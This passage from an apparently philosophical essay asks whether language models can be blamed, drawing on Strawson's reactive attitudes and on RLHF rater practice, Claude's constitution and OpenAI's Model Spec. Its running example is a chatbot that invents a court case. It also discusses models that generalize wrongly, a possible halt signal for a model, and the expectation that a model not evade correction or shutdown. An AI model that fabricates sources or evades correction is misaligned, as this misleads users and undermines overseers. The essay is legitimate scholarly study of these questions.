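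Semler considers four capacities that moral agency plausibly needs. The first is intentional action. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling the desire, and most of our beliefs have no feel. The second is having moral concepts. A person blind from birth cannot know what red looks like but can still have the concept of red, and Semler thinks someone who had never felt pain could likewise know that people want to avoid it and that causing it is usually wrong.

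The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. A responsive agent notices what is morally relevant, treats it as counting for or against an action, and would have acted differently if the relevant facts had been different. People often feel drawn to act on a reason, but they also make moral decisions without that feeling, and sometimes against it. The fourth is moral understanding, for which Semler adapts a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

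An obvious objection is that language models lack empathy. Semler distinguishes representing what others feel from feeling it with them. Psychopaths are usually good at representing others' feelings but poor at sharing them, and some philosophers infer that moral agency requires sharing them. But psychopaths may also have trouble governing themselves rationally, which could explain their failures just as well. Or they may be bad moral agents rather than non-agents, in which case the comparison with psychopaths that Smith and Vickers rely on doesn't support exempting language models from blame.

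Semler then imagines a zombie that has hurt someone. It can explain its reasons and why they were bad, and it offers to compensate the victim. It has no idea how being hurt feels, but Semler sees no reason why this alone should excuse it. Current models do well on Hills's list, at least in writing, but Semler says that simple chatbots are not moral agents and that using moral words correctly in simple ways isn't enough. Responsiveness to reasons is a stricter test than correct usage. We could ask the tenant's question many times, changing only whether the list is for a judge or for a crossword, and see whether the model takes more care when more depends on it. A model that passed many such tests would be a serious candidate for moral agency on Semler's view, whatever we thought about its experience.

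Semler concedes that philosophers who consider emotion central to responsibility, as Strawson and Shoemaker do, will not be convinced. Madva (2019) makes their case in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, a reply to Neil Levy. Levy argues that consciousness is unnecessary for responsibility because zombies can do everything we can, and we can do whatever responsibility requires. Madva answers that the first premise begs the question. A zombie can shout "I'll never forgive you", but it feels no rage, so a Strawsonian would deny that it has blamed anyone.

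The zombie's lack of feeling also matters when it is the target of praise or blame. Madva can imagine congratulating a zombie to encourage it to behave well again, but not praising it wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it felt nothing. On Madva's view, it would be especially repugnant if zombies could hold us responsible without being able to feel our blame in return. Dorna Behdadi, however, has argued that making moral claims on others is already a way of taking part in moral practice. Madva admits that both sides rely on intuitions. The zombie intuition also depends on certainty that the zombie feels nothing. No one knows with certainty what, if anything, a language model feels, so a Strawsonian who sides with Madva has grounds for doubt about blaming it, but no proof that it is exempt.

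On the other side, Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that sophisticated machines without consciousness might be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern. Even if this is right, it gives only limited support for blaming a chatbot, because we love infants without holding them responsible for anything, and Strawson allowed some kinds of love within the objective attitude.

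Emotion and consciousness are also separable, at least in principle. A machine could have a state that did much of what anger does, such as keeping its attention on an injury and making it less willing to cooperate, without feeling angry. If such a state is enough for a reactive attitude, engineers could build the first core capacity on Smith and Vickers's list, and researchers could look for it. If anger has to be felt, as Madva thinks, evidence about how the state works could not settle whether the machine was angry.

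Whether an AI has something at stake is a separate question from whether it has experiences. A corporation feels nothing as a group but can lose its customers, and a being with experiences might be indifferent to its future. Between people, blame threatens things the wrongdoer usually wants, such as trust, affection and a good name. A chatbot that loses the tenant's trust has, as far as anyone can tell, lost nothing it wanted, though the company has lost a customer. The case of an AI agent that needs people's cooperation to finish a long task is less clear, because their distrust can frustrate its aims. Semler would allow that even an agent without consciousness can have desires, including the desire that other people do well, so blame could affect something it wanted. On Madva's view, the agent's plans would have gone badly, but the agent would not have minded.

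## Arguments for attitudes between blame and management

A father who scolds his four-year-old for hitting her brother is doing more than adjusting her behaviour, but he doesn't blame her as he would an adult. Late in his lecture, Strawson admits that his contrast between participant and objective attitudes is crude, and he discusses bringing up a child and psychoanalysis as relationships that fall between the two. Later philosophers have defended mixed attitudes in cases where he would expect us to manage. Their arguments bear on language models because people have to correct models even though nobody has settled whether they are fit targets of blame.

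### Children and patients

According to Strawson, parents cannot take a purely participant or purely objective attitude toward a young child, because the child is "potentially and increasingly capable" of having moral attitudes and of being a proper object of them, but is not yet truly capable of either. Parents therefore compromise, and they keep shifting toward the participant attitude as the child's "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". For example, a two-year-old who says sorry because her father told her to is rehearsing. At ten she may say it and mean it, though the change did not happen on any particular day.

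Beglin adds that parents can care a great deal about how their child treats others without resenting her when she treats them badly. If they hear that she hurt another child at daycare, they may instead worry and wonder whether they are raising her well. A developer who reads the tenant's complaint about the invented case could easily react the same way. The developer would care how the model treats people, but would worry about how it is turning out and direct any reproach at their own work.

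Strawson thinks a psychoanalyst takes a profoundly modified form of the objective attitude toward a patient. The analyst suspends ordinary moral reactions, but with the aim of making that suspension unnecessary. If the treatment works, the patient's behaviour will make sense in terms of conscious purposes rather than only unconscious ones, and other people can again expect of the patient what they expect of anyone. The engineer who installs a citation checker need not have any such aim, because the checker works whether or not the model ever improves.

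### Why the two attitudes don't mix easily

Strawson says that the participant and objective attitudes are opposed without quite excluding each other, but he doesn't explain why. In *Accountability (II)*, Bennett (2008) recalls that he tried to work out the reasons in 1980, failed, and hoped that his failure would provoke Strawson into doing better. But Strawson replied that he saw no need for a strict definition of "reactive", and said nothing about the source of the conflict.

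Bennett's later paper leaves out the failed analysis and makes a claim about psychology. He takes the core of the objective attitude to be inquiry into how something is structured or how it works, and he thinks resentment and gratitude do not easily coexist with such inquiry. He cannot imagine anyone thinking hard about the causes of a man's behaviour while still being furious with him. The inquiry dispels the anger without showing that it was inappropriate, and would do so whether the behaviour turned out to have causes or to be random. Bennett admits that he can't explain how thinking could remove a feeling without discrediting it.

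If he is right, we should be careful about inferring from engineers' calm that people who understand models can see that blaming them is a mistake. An engineer who spends a morning tracing how the invented case got into the tenant's answer will probably not be angry with the model afterwards. But the same engineer might also calm down after working out why a colleague keeps missing deadlines, and the colleague may well deserve the blame.

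Bennett also argues that reactive feelings are out of place wherever an exemption or an excuse applies. In some other cases, such as an analyst's dealings with a patient, the feelings would do so much harm that we should exclude them as a matter of policy. In all remaining cases, they are permissible but never required.

He also denies that people who drop reactive feelings must become isolated from one another. A therapist and client can be closely involved in a shared programme even if the therapist feels nothing that Strawson would call reactive. This may best describe how some people work with a language model on a long task. They argue with it, consider its objections and ask it to redo things, without resenting its mistakes. Beglin would count at least some of this as participation, because they are working out with the model what should matter in the task. For Bennett, it depends on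 whether any reactive feelings come with it, and often they don't.

### Developing a capacity by presupposing it

Anger at a teenager who has let down a friend can partly express a hope about what the teenager can become. McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, thinks expressing such hopes is a large part of what reactive attitudes are for. When we resent someone, we demand better treatment, but we also show that we think them capable of it, so even angry blame is partly encouraging. They may respond by apologising, explaining themselves or becoming indignant, and even indignation shows some sensitivity to the demand. If the exchange goes well, the wrongdoer makes amends, is forgiven and understands something new. McGeer calls this scaffolding, because the exchanges develop and support the capacity they presuppose.

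On this view, it can be appropriate to hold a person responsible even if they have little capacity for moral agency to begin with. McGeer discusses Robert Harris, a murderer with a horrific childhood, whom Watson made a standard example in the philosophy of responsibility. She suspects that Harris's capacity was poorly developed, and thinks this is a reason to hold him responsible, since doing so might develop it. She allows that such cases may also call for a partial retreat to the objective attitude.

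Behdadi, in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, links a similar idea to Manuel Vargas, who argued in 2013 that our practices of praise and blame are justified because they cultivate agency. These practices can make people more responsive to moral considerations and keep them responsive. Vargas and others have since stressed that this depends on people's surroundings, which can support or erode their sensitivity to moral reasons, so we have to keep examining and reforming our practices.

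McGeer accepts that this view partly resembles that of Strawson's optimists, who treat blame as a tool for regulating behaviour, and reads Strawson himself as an indirect consequentialist. On this reading, blame aims to regulate behaviour through people's responses to one another's demands. A person who thought only about the results would undermine this process, just as someone who kept calculating the benefits of a friendship would be a poor friend. McGeer also compares blame to changing someone's mind. There is nothing wrong with offering arguments with the goal of getting a person to give up a false belief, but it is objectionable to think that the goal entitles us to use anything that works, such as a blow to the head or a hypnotic drug.

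Scaffolding works between people because the person who hears the reproach also learns from it. A language model usually doesn't learn from a reproach in this way. The tenant's reproach doesn't change the model's weights, and although the rater's mark helps to change them, it isn't a reproach. So even someone who accepts McGeer's whole theory should not assume that scolding a chatbot has any lasting effect on it.

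A developer could make training much more like scaffolding by having the model reply to people's objections and scoring it on whether its replies were right. Some of the objections would have to be unjust, so that the model did not simply learn to sound contrite. This would still leave open whether the model had come to care about the demand or had only learned to handle it well.

### Responsibility without blame

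Being resented hurts, and people who already struggle to control their actions may be the least able to bear it. The philosopher Hanna Pickard recommends "responsibility without blame" to clinicians who treat disorders of agency, including addiction. As Behdadi describes it, clinicians treat the patient as a responsible agent but leave out the anger and hurtfulness of blame. If a patient breaks a promise to stop drinking, the clinician might ask what happened, expect an honest answer, and keep to a consequence they had agreed on beforehand, all without contempt.

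Jeanette Kennett gives a related argument against exempting mentally ill people from responsibility altogether. She thinks excluding them denies them "psychological visibility" and further weakens both their picture of themselves as agents and their effectiveness as agents.

A user could easily treat a chatbot in Pickard's way. The tenant could write that the third case does not exist, ask how it got into the list, and insist on knowing how to verify the other two. This doesn't require settling whether the model is conscious, and it would probably produce a more reliable list than abuse or silence would. But Pickard's reasons are about patients, who suffer when others blame them and may gain some control over their lives when others expect it of them. We don't know that either is true of a model. If those reasons don't apply, the tenant's firm and friendly message may just be an effective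 prompt.

When a clinician asks a patient to take responsibility, this doesn't usually excuse anyone else, but a chatbot that takes responsibility for its own behavior may reduce the pressure on the company behind it.

### Making claims and answering them

Pickard and Kennett worry about what exemption does to the person we exempt. Behdadi worries more about what it does to the rest of us. The argument concerns moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally in their own right, such as babies and dogs, and it has five steps:

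1. The participant attitude includes a way of seeing others that we cannot have from outside it.
2. We seem to need this way of seeing in order to notice some of the morally relevant facts about moral patients.
3. We therefore have moral reasons not to give it up toward any of them.
4. Anyone who takes a wholly objective attitude toward a moral patient gives it up.
5. We should therefore avoid a wholly objective attitude, and ascribe some moral agency to every moral patient.

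On Behdadi's account, we can ascribe moral agency to a baby without blaming it. Behdadi distinguishes the addressee of a moral claim, who has to answer it, from the addressor, who makes it. We tend to assume that anyone unfit to be an addressee is also unfit to be an addressor. A baby cannot answer a reproach, but we can still treat it as having claims on us, for instance by imagining what it will say about our decisions when it is older. We then see ourselves as answerable to the baby. If we ask only what would keep it healthy and happy, we see it as an object of concern. Behdadi thinks we need both points of view, and that seeing the baby only as an object of concern tends to become paternalism.

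Much of the evidence comes from cases. Charlie Swenson, a cognitively disabled man who did not speak, attended a United Nations drafting meeting on the rights of disabled people and sat at the front of the room, facing the other participants. According to an account that Behdadi cites, Swenson's presence conveyed needs that his mother and allies could not fully represent without him, and prompted a revision of the text. Behdadi's other main example is the "start button" that some trainers teach to dogs and to children. A dog might rest its chin on a surface to show that a frightening procedure may go ahead, so the dog controls when it proceeds and stops. Advocates of the method say it leads trainers to ask questions instead of giving commands as they used to.

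These cases make it plausible that we notice more when we face others as possible critics, but they don't show that we necessarily do, and the argument's second step depends on something close to that. A patient vet might learn as much about a dog's fear just by watching it. Imagined claims can also mislead us, because we supply the words ourselves.

The argument covers language models only if they are moral patients, and nobody knows whether they are. If they are, the argument gives developers a reason to listen to a model's objections, but it gives the tenant no reason to blame the model. A start button for a model would be some way for it to halt a task or training exercise, which engineers would agree to respect. The parallel with the dog is imperfect because a dog trainer teaches the signal but does not decide what the dog fears, whereas training a model could change both its signal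 and whatever the signal is supposed to indicate. A developer who found the interruptions inconvenient could train them away.

### The boundary of the moral community

Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, gives reasons to doubt Bennett's view that it is never simply wrong to stop blaming someone and look at them objectively. In her view, taking the objective attitude toward people changes their standing without their agreement. We treat them as unable to answer for themselves even when we have good reasons to take that attitude, and we wrong them when we have none.

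Some reasons for the objective attitude concern the recipient. It may be unfair to blame people for what they could not control, and cruel to punish people who will feel the pain but not connect it to anything they did. Other reasons concern the person who takes the attitude. The victim of an abusive relationship may detach to protect herself, and a politician may treat opponents as a problem to be handled because that effectively excludes them. Bagnoli doesn't hold that the participant attitude is morally superior, since people can also use blame to oppress, as in scapegoating. But the members of a moral community decide who else belongs to it, and by what standards. Those they exclude may resent it, but their resentment does not have the standing of a member's complaint.

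Developers have a similar power over models, since they decide how much a model's objections count. They might also have both kinds of reasons, some about the model and some about the company. Evidence could disprove "It can't understand a reproach", but "We would lose months if we had to consult it" would be just as true if the model understood perfectly. We should be wary when someone says a model has no moral standing if it would be inconvenient for them that it had any.

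Even so, Bagnoli worries about people who lose a standing they had or never get one they were owed. We don't know that a model is owed any standing, but the users certainly are. A company that answers the tenant's complaint with an automatic apology and a voucher, and never considers whether the tenant is right, is managing a person for its own convenience. Bagnoli's argument applies to that case without any assumption about what models are owed.

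### How far training resembles upbringing or therapy

Parents, therapists and AI developers all try to change another's dispositions, often before it would be fair to hold the other fully responsible for them. The analogy is sound to that extent, and it explains why "managing" can sound too cold for a conscientious developer's work.

Parents decide at first what kind of person they want their child to become, and the child has no say. A developer does the same with a model. In this respect, training is less like therapy, because patients often bring their own complaint to the therapist and can stop coming. But we expect parents to act for the child's sake and to want her to choose her own aims eventually. A developer mostly wants a product that is useful to customers and does no harm. These aims are respectable, and a developer might sincerely hope that the model will come to share them,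 but they are more like an employer's aims in training new staff, who already have lives outside the job.

Children can contest their upbringing almost from birth. A baby who hates the bath screams, and a teenager argues, sometimes rightly, that the curfew is unfair. Parents can punish a protest but can't remove the tendency to protest, so the child's resistance remains some check on them. A model can also object, and a developer can invite its objections and act on them. But if raters mark down answers that object to a policy, training will make such answers rarer whether or not the objections were sound, and the developer will then learn very little from their absence. Parents also influence what their children find objectionable, sometimes thoroughly, but they can't produce twenty versions of the same child and keep the most agreeable, as a developer can with a model.

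The methods of training a model and raising a child are less clearly different than they seem. Training adjusts numbers inside a model, but learning also changes a child's brain, and parents rely on routine, reward and tone of voice long before they can rely on reasons. Bagnoli points out that people can feel the force of blame before they understand what they did wrong, and that this helps them to understand it. The important question is whether the learner eventually changes because they see the reason. An eight-year-old who sees why she should not read her sister's diary may also stop listening at her sister's door without being told to. A rater's preference for one answer over another does not depend on whether the model has seen any reason. Some developers also write out their reasons and train models on them, and experiments are needed to find out whether this changes a model more broadly.

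McGeer objects to the hypnotic drug because its victim could have listened to an argument. At the start of training, a model's weights do not yet produce coherent sentences, so there is nobody to argue with, and adjusting the weights directly does not bypass anyone's reasoning. The objection becomes harder to dismiss once the model can follow an argument and dispute it, if its replies reflect any understanding.

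The analogy is weakest on the question of when management ends. Strawson's parents gradually shift from managing their child to holding the child responsible, and his analyst works toward the patient no longer needing analysis. Parents also know roughly how children turn out, so they can reasonably treat a toddler's apology as practice. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. Even if a developer sincerely promised to relax its control as evidence of a model's good judgement built up, companies replace their models often, and trust earned by one model does not obviously transfer to the next, which may have different weights and different faults.

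Managing someone indefinitely is sometimes acceptable. Some adults need care all their lives, and good carers do not have to justify it as preparation for independence. A developer who never intends to stop managing a model might argue that safety requires this, or that the model is not the kind of thing that could take part in a moral relationship. But that developer cannot also claim, as a parent can, that the control is meant to help the model outgrow it.

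## What developers and raters are told to do: the documents

Companies that train language models publish some of the guidance they give their developers and raters. From these documents we can learn what raters judge, who receives the reasons for a correction, and what a company blames when a model behaves badly, but not how anyone feels about a model.

### What raters judge

An early example is OpenAI's guidance for the raters of InstructGPT, a model it trained with RLHF (Ouyang et al., 2022). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the instruction to "evaluate these outputs to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". The raters compared the model's answers and wrote their own for it to imitate. Under this instruction, the invented court decision in the tenant example counts against an answer because it is false. A rater doesn't need to ask whether the model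 meant to mislead anyone or could have known better.

OpenAI looked for raters who agreed with its researchers. According to Coyne, it used 75% agreement as a flexible cut-off when selecting them, compared their rankings with the researchers' own, and graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. Raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. So the raters received explanations, and could presumably dispute them, while the model received only the resulting rankings and sample answers.

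Other companies instructed raters differently. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2022, let crowdworkers interpret "as they see fit" what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters whether answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". That rule is phrased as a command to a chatbot, but the raters used it to check answers for violations.

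Language models now do some of this judging. Coyne calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model ranks the answers, a major new trend. Early studies found that it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and it costs much less. In one version, constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model judges which answer fits them best. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its current principles for its model Claude for this purpose, among others.

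If an AI judge marks down the invented case, the only people who could be indignant are those who wrote the principles, and they have probably never seen the tenant's question. So if models lack reactive attitudes, probably nobody has a reactive attitude toward this answer.

### How a choice becomes a score

A reward model gives each answer a score, and developers train it so that its scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is:

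P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters, so adding five points to both doesn't change the probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and people have long used it to rank players from the results of their matches.

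Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to the honest answer, which lists only the two real cases, and 1.0 to the answer with the invented case, perhaps because raters have usually preferred fuller answers. The honest answer is 0.8 points behind, so the formula gives it a probability of 0.31. The rater chooses it anyway. The program measures the error by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss.

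| | Score of honest answer | Score of answer with invented case | Probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| After the update | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

A real update would usually move the scores much less and would use many comparisons at once. So far only the reward model has changed. In a later stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

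The formula leaves out how serious a fault is. The pressure to raise the honest answer's score equals one minus the probability of the rater's choice. That pressure is 0.69 before the update and 0.40 after it. If another pair of answers started with the same two scores, but the losing answer's only fault was too many exclamation marks, the loss and the pressure would be the same. Unlike resentment, which depends on how much disregard we see in an act, the size of the correction depends on how badly the reward model predicted the choice. A developer could account for seriousness by asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer, or by scoring honesty separately from style, but would then be deciding how much each fault matters.

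A developer's records can also hide disagreement among raters. If seven out of ten raters prefer the honest answer, the developer can record either a win for that answer or the 70% share. Recording only the win omits the three dissenters, and training keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart. If the developer records the share, training stops widening the gap when the honest answer is about 0.85 points ahead, because the formula then gives a probability of 0.7.

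### Whom a rating addresses

On the face of it, a rating is a verdict on the model. But Coyne's account suggests that raters are mostly telling the company something. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them, called extension, evidence and authority:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If the designers disagree with a rating, they can simply overrule it.
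- **Evidence.** Raters tell the designers something they may not know, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. It would be irrational for the designers to ignore a rating just because they disagree with it.
- **Authority.** Raters help decide how the model should behave. They need not have better information than anyone else, and their decisions count because of who they are, much as a legislature's do.

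Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this kind of authority. A group of raters might gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company had agreed to be bound by their decisions.

Suppose a company's researchers like answers that cite three legal cases, and a rater who used to work in a law office marks one down because she knows the third case is invented. If her role is extension, she has made a mistake, because she failed to predict what the researchers wanted. If it is evidence, she has told them something they need to know. If it is authority, she has voted that the model should not give such answers. In each role, she gives a reason to believe or do something to the designers, not to the model. She may feel that she is rebuking the model, but the company did not hire her to do that.

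Coyne thinks the right role for raters depends on the question. On factual questions, such as whether a court decision exists, the company should treat ratings as evidence and choose raters who know how to check. On matters of style, such as whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral, the company may reasonably use raters to extend its own preferences. On politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends giving raters authority, because the answers affect everyone and reasonable people disagree.

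In practice, even conscientious raters may not know which role they have, or whose judgement their ratings reflect. Coyne points out that someone told to ensure that answers are "harmless" could apply company policy, their own moral views or those of the wider community. The ratings may then mix these standards, which might partly explain why raters often disagree.

The raters' role also affects who is responsible for the result. The designers keep all the responsibility if raters merely extend their preferences, but it is shared to some degree if raters provide evidence or exercise authority. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters' independence but keeps control by dropping those who disagree. Responsibility then seems to have moved to the raters, though the company keeps most of it.

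### Penalties that enforce norms without addressing anyone

One could reply that a rating doesn't need to address the model, because a penalty can enforce a norm without addressing anyone. A town that puts speed bumps outside a school enforces its speed limit without making a demand of any particular driver. Likewise, when raters consistently prefer answers that contain only real cases, invented cases become rarer because they break a norm the raters accept. On this view, training does more than remove defects that some customers dislike, and the norm can guide training even if the model doesn't understand it.

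The reply is right that raters can enforce moral norms, and someone who enforces them may do so out of indignation. But this kind of enforcement is what Strawson means by managing someone, and we can manage people for moral reasons. The reply therefore gives the objective attitude a moral purpose without turning it into the participant attitude. A driver can also work out why the speed bumps are there and complain to the council if they are in the wrong place, but the formula gives the model no comparable opportunity.

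Some philosophers explain blame without moral address. T. M. Scanlon argues that to blame someone is to change one's relationship with them in a way that their attitudes make appropriate. On this account, a company that trusts a model less after it invents a case would be blaming it only if the lower trust responded to something like disregard on the model's part. Losing trust isn't enough, because a manager can also lose trust in a faulty lift.

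Raters can also penalize only what they can see. If they don't look up the cases, they may prefer the fuller list, and then they enforce a norm closer to "don't invent cases that look invented". The training experiments in the next section test what models learn from such penalties.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It names Claude as its primary audience, and several Claude models contributed to the text. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that it refers to Claude mostly in the third person and only occasionally in the second. The third person doesn't rule out moral address, since a school's rules may say what "pupils" must do and still be meant for pupils to read.

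Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer to cultivate good values and judgement in Claude rather than impose strict rules, and they try to explain the rules they do impose because they want Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them". They give two reasons for this approach. Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic wants it to use its judgement as experienced senior professionals do. Training on unexplained rules can also have unwanted effects. For example, if Claude learned to recommend professional help whenever someone discussed their emotions, even when this was not in the person's interest, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

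The same reasoning would apply to the tenant. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude never to name a court decision. Claude would stop inventing them, but it might also learn in general to put avoiding embarrassment above helping people. Askell and Carlsmith are concerned here with something like character, which is the subject of what Shoemaker calls attributability. But they are also predicting the effects of training, and an engineer who didn't care whether it makes sense to blame Claude might make the same prediction.

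Askell and Carlsmith discuss what could go wrong with a model without sounding resentful. They attribute most foreseeable failures to the model's harmful values, limited knowledge of itself or its situation, or lack of wisdom. A model could well invent a case through lack of self-knowledge, if it cannot tell the cases it remembers from plausible ones it has made up. In Strawson's terms, this would be an excuse of the "he didn't know" kind. Harmful values are not an excuse, but Askell and Carlsmith trace them to Anthropic's imperfect training. Similarly, if one of the company's more specific guidelines conflicts with ethics, they think Anthropic most likely worded its principles badly or failed to foresee the situation.

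In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic also says that Claude should take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This resembles Pickard's responsibility without blame. It is less clear what learning from a mistake can mean for Claude, unless Anthropic uses the mistake in later training.

In the same document, Anthropic apologises to any of its models that it may have harmed or wronged through its mistakes. It also commits to explaining its reasoning to Claude, developing ways for Claude to express disagreement, and giving it more autonomy as trust increases. The apology is participant language, but it reverses the roles in the tenant's complaint, because the company is the possible wrongdoer and the model the possible victim. In Behdadi's terms, Anthropic treats Claude as a possible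 addressor of moral claims, which is consistent with doubting that Claude is a fit addressee.

Askell and Carlsmith give Claude reasons even when they ask it to accept being managed. They want it to put "broad safety", meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, above its other ethical principles during the current period of AI development. They explain that a model might have harmful values that no one has noticed, and that people need to be able to correct it before those values do damage. They think a good person in Claude's position would accept this. Claude may disagree with a correction, but should not undermine it, even when confident that it is right.

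An adult can reasonably accept a similar arrangement. A surgeon may agree to follow a safety checklist even when she is sure she doesn't need it, because she knows that surgeons are sometimes sure and wrong. But the hospital needs her agreement, and she could resign if it imposed a checklist she thought harmful. Anthropic hopes Claude will agree to be corrected and trains it to do so, but can correct it without its agreement. Even if the argument for this arrangement is good, presenting it to Claude doesn't give Claude a say in the arrangement.

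Anthropic also tells users how to behave toward Claude. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company's usage policy has barred sustained and needless cruelty to its models since November 2026, but exempts ordinary frustration and pushback. So the tenant can keep typing "you lied to me". Anthropic enforces the rule by letting some Claude models end a conversation as a last resort, an ability it first gave them in August 2025. This resembles the start button that some trainers teach to dogs, but Claude can use it only to end a conversation with a user, not to stop Anthropic from retraining it.

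### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the Spec's primary audience is "not the model but humans". Employees, users and policymakers should be able to read it, argue about it, and tell whether a model's behaviour is intended. When training accidentally teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as "a serious bug" and changes either the behaviour or the Spec.

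OpenAI's explanations of why models fall short of the Spec fit the word "bug", which means a fault in a thing. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec or fail to cover an unusual case. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly in a new situation. We might say something similar about a person who was honest only because someone was watching, and we would think less of him for it. OpenAI describes the model's failure as a problem of generalization, or how behaviour carries over to situations that differ from training.

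OpenAI also distinguished its own goals from the model's. The October 2025 version of the Spec opens with three goals for the company, including protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI explained that this opening was not a direct instruction to the model. Benefiting humanity was OpenAI's goal, and it didn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models were to follow a chain of command, which determines whether instructions from OpenAI, developers or users take priority.

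On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. A model should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people to choose and act for themselves, and take care over its work and those it affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly act in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, so they need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement. The company says it aims to teach models why the principles matter as well as what they require. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and will share results later. The Spec also now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

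This brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic's approach. But Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds that the Spec still consists of rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has, if anything, grown, because OpenAI removed sections instructing the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described such cuts as retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Strawson would presumably agree, since the reactive attitudes respond to whether someone cares about us.

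The new version does give reasons, and a model that accepted them could apply them to cases that nobody had written down. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI explains that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in the cases its users did not foresee, while one that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. For example, GPT should help a user reconsider sending an angry email, but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The passage applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec.

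OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), GPT should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that it should flag disagreements with decisions people have made. Asking for a model's disagreement fits the participant attitude if the company might change its mind in response, but it fits the objective attitude just as well if the company wants to know about disagreement as a warning sign, as an engineer would want to know about an unusual vibration.

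OpenAI made a small change to the Spec that matters for blame. The earlier version listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new list has third-party manipulation, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures originating with GPT, so it no longer separates misaligned goals from execution errors. Mowshowitz would have liked to keep them apart, and the distinction matters to anyone interested in quality of will. An assistant who invents a case because he wants to get rid of the tenant differs morally from one who confuses two real cases, even if the list he hands over is the same. Knowing that the failure started with the model may be enough for safety planning, but we would need the dropped distinction to decide whether there was anything to resent.

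### Participant and objective language

We can sort passages by what they presuppose about the model. Participant language treats it as able to accept a point, disagree or have claims on others. Objective language describes it as the result of a process that people control and may need to repair.

| What the company writes | Source | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Claude should understand Anthropic's reasons and ideally agree with them | Askell and Carlsmith | Participant |
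| Anthropic cares about Claude's wellbeing partly for Claude's own sake | Askell and Carlsmith | Participant, but without holding Claude responsible |
| Narrow training can change how a model understands itself | Askell and Carlsmith | Objective |
| People must be able to correct flawed values before they spread | Askell and Carlsmith | Objective |
| GPT should tell people when it disagrees with their decisions | Mowshowitz, on the October 2026 Spec | Either, depending on what OpenAI does with the answer |
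| Behaviour that training has taught by accident is a serious bug | OpenAI, March 2026 | Objective |

The constitution contains much more participant language than the Spec does, but most of it is explanation, concern or an offer to listen, and hardly any is blame. When Askell and Carlsmith discuss what could be wrong with a model, they switch to the language of training and oversight. A parent who reasons with a child at dinner and then discusses her with a doctor makes a similar switch. But the parent would also sometimes scold the child, and Anthropic leaves that out.

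### When reasons are a training tool

A document that a company uses in training is poor evidence of the company's attitude, because the company may have chosen its stated reasons for their effect on the model. Askell and Carlsmith say openly that the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and Azar reports that Anthropic uses it to produce artificial training text and to rank answers. Askell and Carlsmith also explain that they use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, and because encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. In a statement in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Anthropic says that models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour so that they can apply broad principles in new situations.

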